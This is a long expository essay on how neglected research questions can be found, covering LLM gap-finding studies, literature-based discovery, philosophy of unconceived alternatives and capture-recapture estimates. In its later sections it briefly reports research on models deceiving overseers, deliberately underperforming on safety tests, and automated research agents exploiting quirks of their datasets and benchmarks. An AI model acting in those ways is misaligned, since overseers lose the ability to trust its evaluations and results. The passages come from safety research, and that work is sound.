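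Salem and colleagues give an example of an inferred gap. A compound improves a biological marker in mice, but the marker doesn't reliably predict how patients fare. So nobody knows whether the compound helps patients, even if the paper reporting the result never says so.

One study tested whether language models can infer research gaps, using 212 paragraphs from 137 biomedical articles. Each paragraph included a statement about what research was still needed. The model received the paragraph without that statement, along with three worked examples of the task, and had to propose gaps, cite evidence for each and explain the connection. It passed if a separate language model judged that any proposal and the hidden statement implied each other. GPT-5 passed on 179 paragraphs, or 84%. Without the worked examples, even GPT-5 produced vague restatements and unsupported speculation.

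The 84% figure is probably an overestimate. The models could make several guesses about a paragraph, and wrong guesses did not lower their scores. They may also have read some of the articles during training, including the hidden sentences. The models sorted their proposals into more and less probable groups, and put between 10% and 24% of the correct ones in the less probable group, so a reader who looked only at the more probable group would have missed them.

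A more basic problem is that the right answers were sentences the authors had written, which the researchers hid to turn stated gaps into unstated ones. The result is good evidence that a model can reason from a set of findings to the question an expert would raise next, which is useful when authors don't raise it, but not that a model can find a question the authors missed. If GPT-5 had proposed a better question than the authors did, its answer would have counted as wrong.

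*AI-Supervisor* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents extract the methods and limitations of papers and then check one another's proposed gaps. On 27 tasks, the system had a precision of 81% and a recall of 100%, compared with 68% and 93% for a language model working alone. These scores have the same limitation, since they depend on how well the gaps matched a set answer for each task.

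Asking scientists to judge the proposals avoids the need for a predetermined correct answer. Salem and colleagues had GPT-4o read 24 full articles from 19 fields, then asked 18 of the articles' authors about the gaps it proposed. Of these, 83% agreed that the gaps were real, while 56% fully agreed and another 26% partly agreed that the questions were still open. They were less impressed by the research GPT-4o proposed to fill the gaps, and judged 35% of it invalid, mainly because it was not feasible.

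These results are encouraging, but GPT-4o processed one article at a time, so it had little information about whether another team had already closed a gap. The authors could also have agreed with a proposal because they had thought of it years before. The survey included no question about which gaps were new to them, the most useful information for someone looking for overlooked questions.

### A test on a whole literature

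In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested newer tools on a whole body of research. Schultz had led a review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The team gave three AI tools all the articles, but not the review, and asked what research was missing. Two experts scored the answers without knowing which tool had written them.

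NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, listed four gaps, all of which the articles had already stated. Codex and Claude Code, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked. For example, Claude Code found that some articles use "plume" for dry air high up while others use it for the moist air beneath, and that researchers had no agreed test for whether an event was a Spanish plume. This confusion was one of the published review's central findings. Codex and Claude Code also made recommendations similar to the review's main ones, such as studying plumes that produce no storms.

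The missing definition matters because an ordinary list of weather topics would not include it, and neither would a list of paired topics. Software can therefore find some unlisted questions by inference, at least when the evidence for them is scattered through papers it has read. However, Schultz and colleagues had found this gap first and published it more than a year before the test, so the models could have seen it in training. The instructions also specified which themes the tools should write about. Each tool gave only one answer, and the two experts disagreed about the quality of the answers. Schultz rated Claude Code's highest and NotebookLM's lowest, while the other expert rated all three about equally.

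The tools did much worse when they had to find the articles themselves. The best of five tools found 42 of the 102 articles, and together they found 57. They found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Lack of access explained much of the shortfall. After the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. A gap that an AI tool reports may therefore be a question already answered in an older article behind a paywall.

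The tools also classified many passing mentions as substantial discussions. Of the 102 articles, 84 mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing, and the tools misclassified between 40% and 79% of these. A tool that made this error when measuring coverage would hide real gaps, because it would count subjects as researched when papers had only mentioned them.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The idea of linking separate literatures is much older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers close and cuts off the blood. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes the reasoning:

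1. Articles on Raynaud's included a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their red blood cells were unusually stiff.
2. Swanson then searched the research on these properties of blood for articles whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of those articles showed that eating fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. If thick blood and stiff cells contribute to Raynaud's, fish oil might relieve it.

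Raynaud's and fish oil are an example of a combination gap. Published work had already linked each of them to properties of blood, but nobody had put the two claims together.

Doctors soon tested the idea. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and then put their hands in cold water. After six weeks, patients on fish oil could withstand the cold for a median of 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3 minutes. The benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. Among these patients, five of the 11 on fish oil who had attacks at the start later had none in the same test, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Swanson cited an early report of the trial as support for the method in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive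 Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). That is reasonable, but the trial was small, and the doctors might have run it without Swanson, since the reason they gave was that fish oil helps blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply.

Finding the same link is harder when a program is given only one of the two subjects. In closed discovery, a researcher already suspects that two subjects are related and searches for what connects them. In open discovery, the researcher starts with one subject and searches for others that might be related to it, which produces far more candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tried open discovery from Raynaud's and ranked fish oil 1,025th by one method and 1,512th by another. It also notes that Swanson had not used open discovery in this case.

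Filtering the candidates helps. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and trained a classifier to discard bridges that were unlikely to be useful. Fish oil ranked between 141st and 45th, depending on the filters and the ranking rule. Even when it ranked 45th, a doctor would have had to consider 44 other suggestions first, and the researchers already knew the answer they wanted the program to find.

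### Predicting links between concepts

Later researchers turned Swanson's search into a prediction problem. They represent a literature as a network in which each point is a concept, such as a disease or a drug, and a line links two concepts that appear in the same paper. A program learns which features of unlinked pairs tended to precede a new link, then scores the pairs that are still unlinked. One such feature is the number of concepts linked to both members of a pair. Raynaud's and fish oil were both linked to at least two, thick blood and stiff red cells. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* is an early example of this approach in biomedicine.

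A simpler method looks for pairs that are missing although both topics are common. *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature* takes the subject headings that librarians assign to articles and estimates how often two headings would appear together by chance:

$$\text{expected articles} = n \times p_A \times p_B$$

Here *n* is the number of articles in the field, and the *p* values are the shares of articles with each heading. If a field has 2,000 articles on falls, of which 15% concern exercise and 10% concern dementia, about 30 should concern both. If none does, the pair is a gap. *Anne O'Tate*, a free search tool for the medical database PubMed, has a button that lists such pairs. It considers only headings that appear on more than a tenth of the articles, and only pairs expected in more than ten articles. These limits avoid most of the meaningless blanks in a large grid, but they exclude any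 topic that few people have studied.

These methods can find combination gaps but not unlisted questions, because both concepts in a pair must already have names and enough papers about them. They also miss many combinations. *The Implicitome*, a resource that predicts links between genes and diseases, left out more than half of the possible pairs because too little had been written about the gene, the disease or both. The neglected genes that Stoeger and colleagues identified are the most likely to be left out.

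### Why tests with a cut-off date reward popular questions

Researchers usually test link prediction by giving the program only the papers published before a certain date, having it propose new links, and counting how many appear in later papers. The test needs no panel of experts, and researchers can repeat it for many dates. It is harder to run fairly with a language model, because the model's training data may include the later papers.

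A program scores well on this test by predicting what scientists will study, whether or not they should study it. Suppose a program reads papers up to 2015 and proposes ten links between concepts. By 2020 scientists have published on six of them, so its precision is 60%. One of the other four is an important question that nobody has taken up. Replacing it with a fashionable topic that scientists did publish on would have raised the precision to 70% but made the list less useful to anyone looking for neglected questions. Many of the links counted as successes are also trivial, because two concepts can appear in the same paper without having an informative connection.

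In gene research, for example, biologists kept returning to familiar genes, so a program that learned their habits would do well on the test by recommending those genes again. A high score is evidence that scientists find a program's proposals plausible. The proposals that failed the test may be more useful for finding neglected questions, but an expert would have to separate the important ones from the many that deserved to be ignored.

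### What language models propose

Language models can do more than link named concepts, but in practice they favour links. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 ideas from papers published at machine learning conferences and in *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed. It classed 12% of the human ideas as meant to connect separate literatures, methods or lines of evidence, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas.

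The imbalance grew worse when Chen and colleagues turned on extended reasoning. The share of ideas that bridged literatures rose from 50% to 71% in Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52% to 59% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the models summaries of the full papers did not make either model's ideas more like the human ones. Replacing a specific part of an existing method was the main operation in 9% of human ideas and 1% of the two models' ideas.

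The instructions asked for gaps across several papers, which encourages combining their ideas, but the tendency to propose combinations remained when the wording changed. A stronger objection is that the human ideas had all passed peer review, and scientists may brainstorm many more combinations than they publish. Even so, someone who asks a language model for gaps should expect a long list of combinations, and these are the gaps that people find hardest to sort into neglected questions and harmless blanks.

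Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, asked whether such questions are good. They worked out the research questions behind 746 computer science papers. For each one, they gave models the earlier papers that had inspired it and asked them to propose five questions. The closest of GPT-5.5's five usually shared little more than a broad topic with the published question. The researchers did not count this as a failure, because the same background can support many good questions.

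For 50 cases, two experts judged whether the published question or GPT-5.5's best one was less obvious, without knowing which was which. Two language models made the same comparison.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

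The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. When the researchers asked the language models to score narrowness directly, the results were closer to the experts' views, so some of the disagreement may have come from the judges using different criteria. The published questions came from highly cited papers, so GPT-5.5 could fall short of them and still propose questions worth studying. The experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases, so it would be risky to rely on one person's opinion, and riskier to rely on one language model to judge whether another's questions are new.

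The experts did not rate importance, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether GPT-5.5 found neglected questions. The closest evidence comes from the survey by Salem and colleagues. Of the authors who only partly agreed that GPT-4o's gaps were still open, 67% thought filling them might significantly advance the field.

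## Whether these methods can reveal questions nobody has listed

Claude Code could infer that meteorologists had no agreed test for a Spanish plume because the conflicting uses of the word were all in the articles it read. Many overlooked questions leave no such trace. The suspicion that systematic methods find only the gaps someone has already imagined rests on a short argument:

1. A gap is an absence relative to a list. Nobody can find a blank cell until the grid has that cell.
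2. The list consists of questions that someone could express when drawing it up.
3. A question outside the list therefore leaves no visible absence, however carefully anyone counts.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The first is true almost by definition for anyone who finds gaps by counting. The second is vaguer, because "someone" might mean the committee that wrote the list or anyone at all, and "could express" might mean that a person had thought of the question or only that the words for it existed.

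### Ways around the argument

A complete catalogue does not depend on the second premise. Sequencing listed thousands of genes before any biologist had a question about them, but biologists still have to think of what to ask about each gene.

Crossing several lists also produces questions that nobody has thought of. If falls researchers list 40 causes, 30 outcomes and 20 groups of patients, no committee will have considered all 24,000 combinations, yet any blank cell among them is visible. So the argument is wrong about combination gaps, but it still holds for questions that need a heading missing from the lists.

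Through open surveys, a committee can find questions that its own members haven't thought of. For example, it can learn about the fear of falling from older people who have it. But these surveys can find only questions that someone has already thought of.

Anomalies, observations that don't fit what researchers expect, are the best challenge to the first premise. In 1976, Marks and Bebbington noticed without a list that their patients' fear of falling was unexplained. However, an anomaly doesn't identify the right question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a failed prediction shows that some belief is wrong, but not which one.

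When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers asked whether an unknown planet was pulling it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them asked the same question and searched for a planet that did not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity, which Einstein supplied in 1915. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years by then, so a list of open problems could have included it, but not the questions that only make sense in Einstein's theory.

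The argument is therefore right about counting but too pessimistic about other ways of finding questions. Researchers can find new questions through a catalogue, a survey or an odd result. The hardest questions to find are those that need an idea nobody has had and have not yet produced an observation anybody finds puzzling.

### Splitting a word that covers too much

Sometimes the words for a question exist, but one of them has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers use "AI alignment" for at least three different aims.

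| Aim | What researchers want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | A moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that would not lead to a takeover |

Work towards one aim can set back another. Making a model less likely to invent facts may improve social judiciousness by reducing the misinformation it spreads, but Jha and colleagues point out that it might also make a model with bad goals better at deceiving its overseers. They propose measuring how often methods that reduce invented facts also increase abilities useful for scheming. They also ask whether models that understand their own situation better become more able to underperform deliberately on safety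 tests.

Jha and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that researchers cannot state questions about such trade-offs without first separating the aims. Their question about safety tests mentions none of the three aims, and a researcher who had never read the paper could ask it. Jha and colleagues also acknowledge that other writers had noticed the possible conflict earlier.

A weaker version of the claim, that separate scores can reveal questions a combined score hides, is convincing. Suppose a team gives each method a single "alignment" score, and one method gains ten points for social judiciousness but loses ten for takeover avoidance. The team would record no effect and have no reason to investigate. If it scored each aim separately, it would see the conflict and could ask what caused it. The broad heading "falls and their effects" in the invented gap map similarly hid the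 fear of falling.

Once someone has separated the aims, the new questions are ordinary combination gaps. Three aims form three pairs, and a reviewer can check whether anyone has tested a given method for a conflict within each pair. Splitting headings is therefore a practical way to add questions to a list if the reviewer can tell which headings to split. Conflicting definitions are a useful clue. Jha and colleagues began by comparing how researchers define alignment, and Claude Code's best finding also concerned a term that authors used in two ways. But this clue only appears where researchers already disagree about a word, so it won't reveal a mistake they all make.

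### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about scientific theories. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill warned that a hypothesis can fit all the known facts and still be wrong, because there may be a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to develop this concern into an argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*.

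Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out its rivals. This works only if they have considered all the serious rivals, and Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so. For example, mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. Stanford says the evidence available at each stage also supported the later theories, which nobody had thought of yet. He infers that today's best theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

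His most detailed cases come from early research on heredity, which Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring, and didn't consider that some inherited material might cause both. Francis Galton overlooked the possibility that the effect of one hereditary unit depends on its relations to others. August Weismann didn't think of a way for specialised cells, such as those in muscle, to keep a full copy of the body's hereditary information.

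Stanford's argument concerns theories, but it seems to apply to research questions too, because the questions an unconceived theory would raise are usually unconceived as well. A biologist who shared Darwin's assumption would have asked how a parent's features produce a child's, but would have had no reason to ask what inherited material was made of. *Unconceived alternatives and scientific realism*, a special issue of the philosophy journal Synthese, includes a paper that extends the argument to methods, instruments, experiments and values.

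Several of the main replies defend belief in current science but do not address the problem of neglected questions. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists fail to conceive of theories that their successors will adopt, but replies that parts of a theory can survive anyway. For instance, physicists had very different ideas of the electron, but all of them believed in negative charge, which they could manipulate in experiments. This may be a good reason to trust physics, but an audit is concerned with what scientists have failed to conceive of, and Chakravartty accepts that such failures happen. Philip Kitcher replies that critics should produce a rival theory before asking anyone to doubt the current one. That rule is reasonable for deciding what to believe, but in an audit it would mean that nobody could suspect a list of being incomplete without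 already knowing what was missing.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith raise the more relevant objection that Stanford's cases mostly show the failures of individuals. Other scientists supplied the ideas that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had missed, and did so fairly quickly by historical standards. Science now has far more people, so it might overlook less.

Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answers that modern scientists are more numerous but also more alike. Many early scientists lived on private wealth and could study what they liked, while today's scientists depend on colleagues for jobs, grants and publication. He cites a 1977 experiment in which referees were more likely to recommend a paper, and rated its methods more highly, if it agreed with their theoretical views. He also cites models by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who share more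 information reach agreement faster but are more likely to settle on a mistaken or inferior view.

This evidence supports the modest conclusion that scientists do not all search independently of one another. It doesn't establish Stanford's stronger claim that science is now more vulnerable to unconceived alternatives than it used to be. A cautious referee can keep an unusual idea out of a journal, but someone must already have conceived the idea to submit it.

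Ruhmkorff's own objection is that the historical sample is biased. Stanford's cases are all theories that scientists later replaced with new ones, so each necessarily had an unconceived alternative. The sample can't include cases in which scientists had already thought of every serious possibility, because nobody can identify them. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without being able to confirm that a place has none.

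The history of neglected questions has the same bias. Doctors later noticed the fear of falling, which is how people know it was once missing. Such cases prove that past lists were incomplete, but they can't show how many questions are missing from a list today. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, a later paper by Ruhmkorff, suggests that defenders of current theories still need to provide evidence that plausible unconceived alternatives are unlikely. A similar standard seems fair for research portfolios. Nobody should assume that a list is complete, but estimating how incomplete it is requires evidence about the present.

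### What two lists imply about a third

The overlap between separate searches is one source of such evidence. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then fishing again. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this capture-recapture method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 for fish entering a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl.

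The same reasoning applies to research questions. Suppose one panel lists 40 questions about a field, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first panel found 20 of the second panel's 30 questions, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the questions, its 40 imply a total of 60. In general,

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of questions on both. The panels named 50 different questions between them, so about 10 are on neither list.

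The formula assumes that the panels worked independently and that every question was equally easy to think of. If the panel members trained in the same departments and read the same journals, the overlap might rise from 20 to 27. The estimated total would then fall to about 44. The lists would contain 43 different questions, so only 1 or 2 would appear to be missing.

If the field has 60 questions in both cases, the panels have now missed 17 instead of 10, so the estimated number of missed questions has fallen while the true number has risen. The experts agree here because they have all looked in the same place, and their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that they have covered everything.

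A margin of error does not reveal this problem. Webster and Kemp derive an expected number of missing items for searches that stop at a fixed number of finds:

$$\text{missing} = \frac{(n_1 - m + 1)(n_2 - m + 1)}{m - 2}$$

For the independent panels, this gives about 13 missing questions (standard deviation 7), which is higher than the simple estimate of 10 because it allows for the chance of a much larger total. For the like-minded panels, it gives about 2 (standard deviation 2). The second result looks more precise but is much further from the truth. This is possible because the standard deviation covers only luck in what each panel found.

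Like shared habits, obvious questions make the estimate too low, because even panels that have never met will both list them, and their overlap will be too large. The estimate can be too high if the panels have opposite interests. If one lists mostly biological questions and the other mostly social ones, their overlap will be too small.

Adding a different kind of searcher helps to show whether agreement among specialists is misleading. Suppose the field in fact has 60 questions, and a panel of patients lists 20, of which 14 are among the specialists' 43. Treating the specialists' combined list as one search and the patients' list as another gives an estimated total of about 61. The three panels have listed 49 different questions, so about 12 appear to be missing, compared with the 1 or 2 implied by the specialists' lists alone. Two language models that tend to make the same mistakes, or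 repeated runs of a single model, would be a poor substitute for the patients.

### Questions that only one person raises

When there are more than two searchers, the number of items that only one of them found is informative. If most items turned up once, there are probably many more to find. If most turned up several times, the searchers are probably running out. The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula for the least number of items that everyone has missed:

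$$f_0 \geq \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here *f*₁ is the number of items found exactly once, *f*₂ is the number found exactly twice, and *f*₀ is the number never found.

The reason it is a minimum matters for unlisted questions. Suppose that a group of searchers can be expected to raise a given question λ times on average, with a different λ for each question. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the chances that they raise it zero times, once and twice are

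$$e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}}{2}$$

Adding each expression over all the questions gives the expected values of *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra, then implies that *f*₁² is at most 2*f*₀*f*₂, and rearranging this gives Chao's formula. The two sides are equal only if every question is equally easy to raise. The more the questions differ, the further the true number of missing questions can exceed the minimum.

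A question that nobody in the group could think of has a λ of zero. It adds one to *f*₀ and nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂, so Chao's formula gives the same answer whether there are ten such questions or ten thousand. The formula can estimate how many more questions the group would have raised with more time or more members, but not how many questions the group could not think of.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses similar counts to answer a different question. If *n* is the total number of finds, including repeats, the chance that the next find will be something new is roughly

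$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Respondents suggested 16 missing areas of AI research to O'Brien and colleagues. The table gives three hypothetical sets of counts for how many people suggested each area, to show why such counts are worth publishing.

| Areas suggested by one person | Areas suggested by two people | Further areas missing (Chao's minimum) | Chance that the next suggestion is new (Good–Turing) |
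|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 12 | 4 | 18 | 60% |
| 16 | 0 | 120 | 100% |

The last row uses a variant of Chao's formula for cases where no suggestion appeared twice, and its estimate is very unreliable because there is so little data. Still, the same 16 suggestions could mean that the specialists had almost nothing to add or that they had barely started. O'Brien and colleagues could have distinguished these cases with one more column of numbers.

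Even in the first row, the list could be missing many areas, because the result would mean only that asking more technical specialists of the same kind was unlikely to produce many new ones.

### How well the estimates work

Reviewers of medical research have used capture-recapture to estimate how many studies their searches missed. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) looked for clinical trials in about ten years of the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, once through Medline and once by hand. From the overlap, they estimated that there were 160 trials (95% confidence interval 158 to 164) and that the two searches together had missed only two.

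The two searches were plausibly independent because they missed trials for different reasons. The Medline search missed trials with poor indexing or vague abstracts, while the hand searchers overlooked some. But Spoor and colleagues had no third source to check the total against, and their estimate covered only trials published in one journal.

Reviews that search several databases need a more complicated model, because databases often contain the same articles. The analyst has to decide which overlaps to treat as dependence, and this choice can change the estimate considerably. In *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011), the best model the researchers chose by hand gave an estimate of 82 missed articles for one review, while an automatic procedure gave 127. For another review the estimates were 140 and 188, and the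 confidence intervals barely overlapped.

In the most informative test, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, 2024) used 94 sets of documents that people had already sorted into relevant and irrelevant, so the right answer was known. They simulated a review in which five programs took turns suggesting the next document to read. Four learned from earlier decisions in different ways, and the fifth chose at random.

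One collection had 2,481 documents, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 documents, the programs had found 92 of the relevant ones, including 40 that only one program had found and 33 that exactly two had found. Chao's formula adds 24, for a total of 116:

$$92 + \frac{40^2}{2 \times 33} \approx 116$$

The true total of 120 was well within the 95% confidence interval of 103 to 145. The Good–Turing estimate for the same counts is 40 out of 165 finds, so about a quarter of further finds would have been new.

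The results were weaker across all the collections. Bron and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times for each collection and stopped each run when the estimate implied that the programs had found 95% of the relevant documents. The programs had actually found 84% on average, and had reached 95% in only a tenth of the runs. When the researchers based the stopping rule on the upper end of the confidence interval instead, the average rose to 96%, although three runs in ten still fell short of the target.

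Some of this error probably comes from the stopping rule. The software checked the estimate after every ten documents and stopped the first time it was low enough, so it tended to stop when the estimate happened to be below the true value. An auditor who kept surveying experts until a list appeared complete would make the same mistake.

Conditions in this test were also unusually favourable. Bron and colleagues had deliberately made the programs different from one another, and every relevant document was already in the collection, whereas no such collection exists for questions that nobody has formulated.

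Bron and colleagues mention that software engineers have applied these estimates to hidden faults in programs. Suppose five inspectors read the same code separately and find 30 different faults, of which 12 are found by only one inspector and 9 by exactly two. Chao's formula implies that at least eight more remain. If the inspectors all concentrate on the most conspicuous faults, the estimate will be too low for the same reason it is with like-minded panels. They may also all miss a fault that appears only when the program runs alongside another one, because they can't see it by reading the code.

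An estimate of what was missed is easier to check in software inspection than in research planning. A fault that every inspector missed may later crash the program, so engineers can eventually compare the estimate with what went wrong, but a neglected question may never cause a failure that anyone traces back to it.

### Removing known questions to test a method

Seeding tests a search method on items already known to exist. An auditor could remove 20 known questions from a list, give the shortened list to a panel or a program, and ask what is missing. If the method recovers 18 of them, its recall on the removed questions is 90%. If it also proposes 45 good questions that were never on the list, the auditor might conclude that these are 90% of the unlisted questions and that another five remain.

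This is capture-recapture again, with the removed questions in place of marked fish. It works only if unlisted questions are as easy to find as the removed ones.

Even for published studies, a method that finds most known items on average can do badly on a particular subject. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three search filters, which are sets of terms meant to pick out trials in Medline, on 1,456 trials that reviewers had already found. The filters recovered 98%, 94% and 91% of them. But for one of the 105 reviews the trials came from, the filters missed 10, 16 and 23 trials respectively. The best filter missed 34 trials in total, so this one review accounted for almost a third of its misses.

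A search can also recover every known item and still be incomplete. Bron and colleagues tested a rule in which a reviewer samples documents at random until they have ten relevant ones, then searches from scratch and stops after finding the same ten. On average, the second search had found 92% of the relevant documents when it stopped, but it had found at least 95% in only 48% of the runs and all of them in 19%. Ten items are too few to reveal small omissions, since a search that finds 90% of all items will recover all ten of a random sample about 35% of the time.

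Those ten documents were at least a random sample of what the search was looking for, but nobody can take a random sample of unimagined questions. An auditor has to test a method on questions that someone has already put into words and usually studied. If the auditor removes the fear of falling from a modern list, almost any geriatrician or language model could restore it, because the subject now has its own name and a large literature. Restoring it would be poor evidence that the same method could have found the question in 1970.

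Suppose a field has 50 questions that its experts could think of if asked and 50 that they could not. A method that finds 90% of the first group and none of the second has a true recall of 45%. A seeded test would give an estimate of 90%, because all the seeds are questions that people can think of. The estimate would still be 90% if the second group had 500 questions.

A fairer test would use only material from before a question was recognised. For the fear of falling, the auditor would supply literature from before 1976 and check whether the method identified it as a subject to study. Like the cut-off tests of link prediction, this is hard to do fairly with language models. It also has the bias that Ruhmkorff found in Stanford's cases, since an auditor can use only questions that people eventually noticed, and these may have been easier to notice than the rest.

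Seeding gives stronger evidence when a method fails the test than when it passes. If a panel cannot recover important questions that its field has studied for decades, it is unlikely to find ones that nobody has raised.

### Acting on a number without a question

An estimate that ten questions are missing gives a funder a reason to delay calling a list complete, to keep an open category in the next survey, or to pay for a search by people with a different background. A low estimate deserves less weight than a high one, because shared habits and obvious questions both make the estimates too low.

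The estimate can't help the funder choose a project, because it doesn't identify the ten questions. It also can't correct a coverage figure. Suppose a portfolio addresses 45 of 50 listed questions of equal importance, so its coverage is 90%. If ten unlisted questions exist, each as important as a listed one, the true figure is 75%. If one of the ten is instead as important as 40 listed questions, coverage is about 45%. The overlap between the lists would be the same in both cases, because it depends on how often people raise a question, not on how important it is.

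## Auditing the coverage of AI-produced alignment research

Scholars developed these methods for research by people, who rarely produce more on a subject than a committee can read. AI agents can now run hundreds of alignment experiments in a few days. In the best-documented cases, people chose the problem and how to score results, and the agents searched for a method that would raise the score.

### Two experiments with automated researchers

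In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score after teaching} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

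If the teacher scores 60%, the student could reach 80%, and the student gets to 75% after the teaching, the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, with a shared forum for their findings and a server that scored each idea. They reached 0.97, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks, neither of which they had worked on.

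The method did not carry over to Anthropic's own production training. When the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The trial was limited because Anthropic tested a single idea with a simple scoring method. But the company also observed that the agents tend to exploit features peculiar to the models and datasets they are given.

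A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. An agent read a literature survey, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours.

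The agents' best methods closed between 26% of the gap to a perfect score (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

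In both experiments, the choice of problem depended on what people could already measure. For the April experiment, Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has one objective measure of success. The August experiment included only failures that had benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that some failures have none, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, and that this leaves agents with "nothing to hill-climb against". Another version of the paper includes this limit in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

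Agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own training method as in 30 runs that started from a human idea. But people had already selected the failure to address, sycophancy. The agents never had to decide whether it deserved the effort more than something nobody had measured, so the result does not show that they can set their own research direction.

### Choosing what to measure

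Cotton-Barratt classes running experiments as empirical research, and choosing what to measure as part of conceptual research. A third type, direct work, makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. It is closer to engineering than to science.

The April experiment was empirical. Most of the August study was too, although one part was close to direct work: Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Neither experiment tested conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical work to become plentiful first, which would make specifying the metrics the agents should try to improve more valuable.

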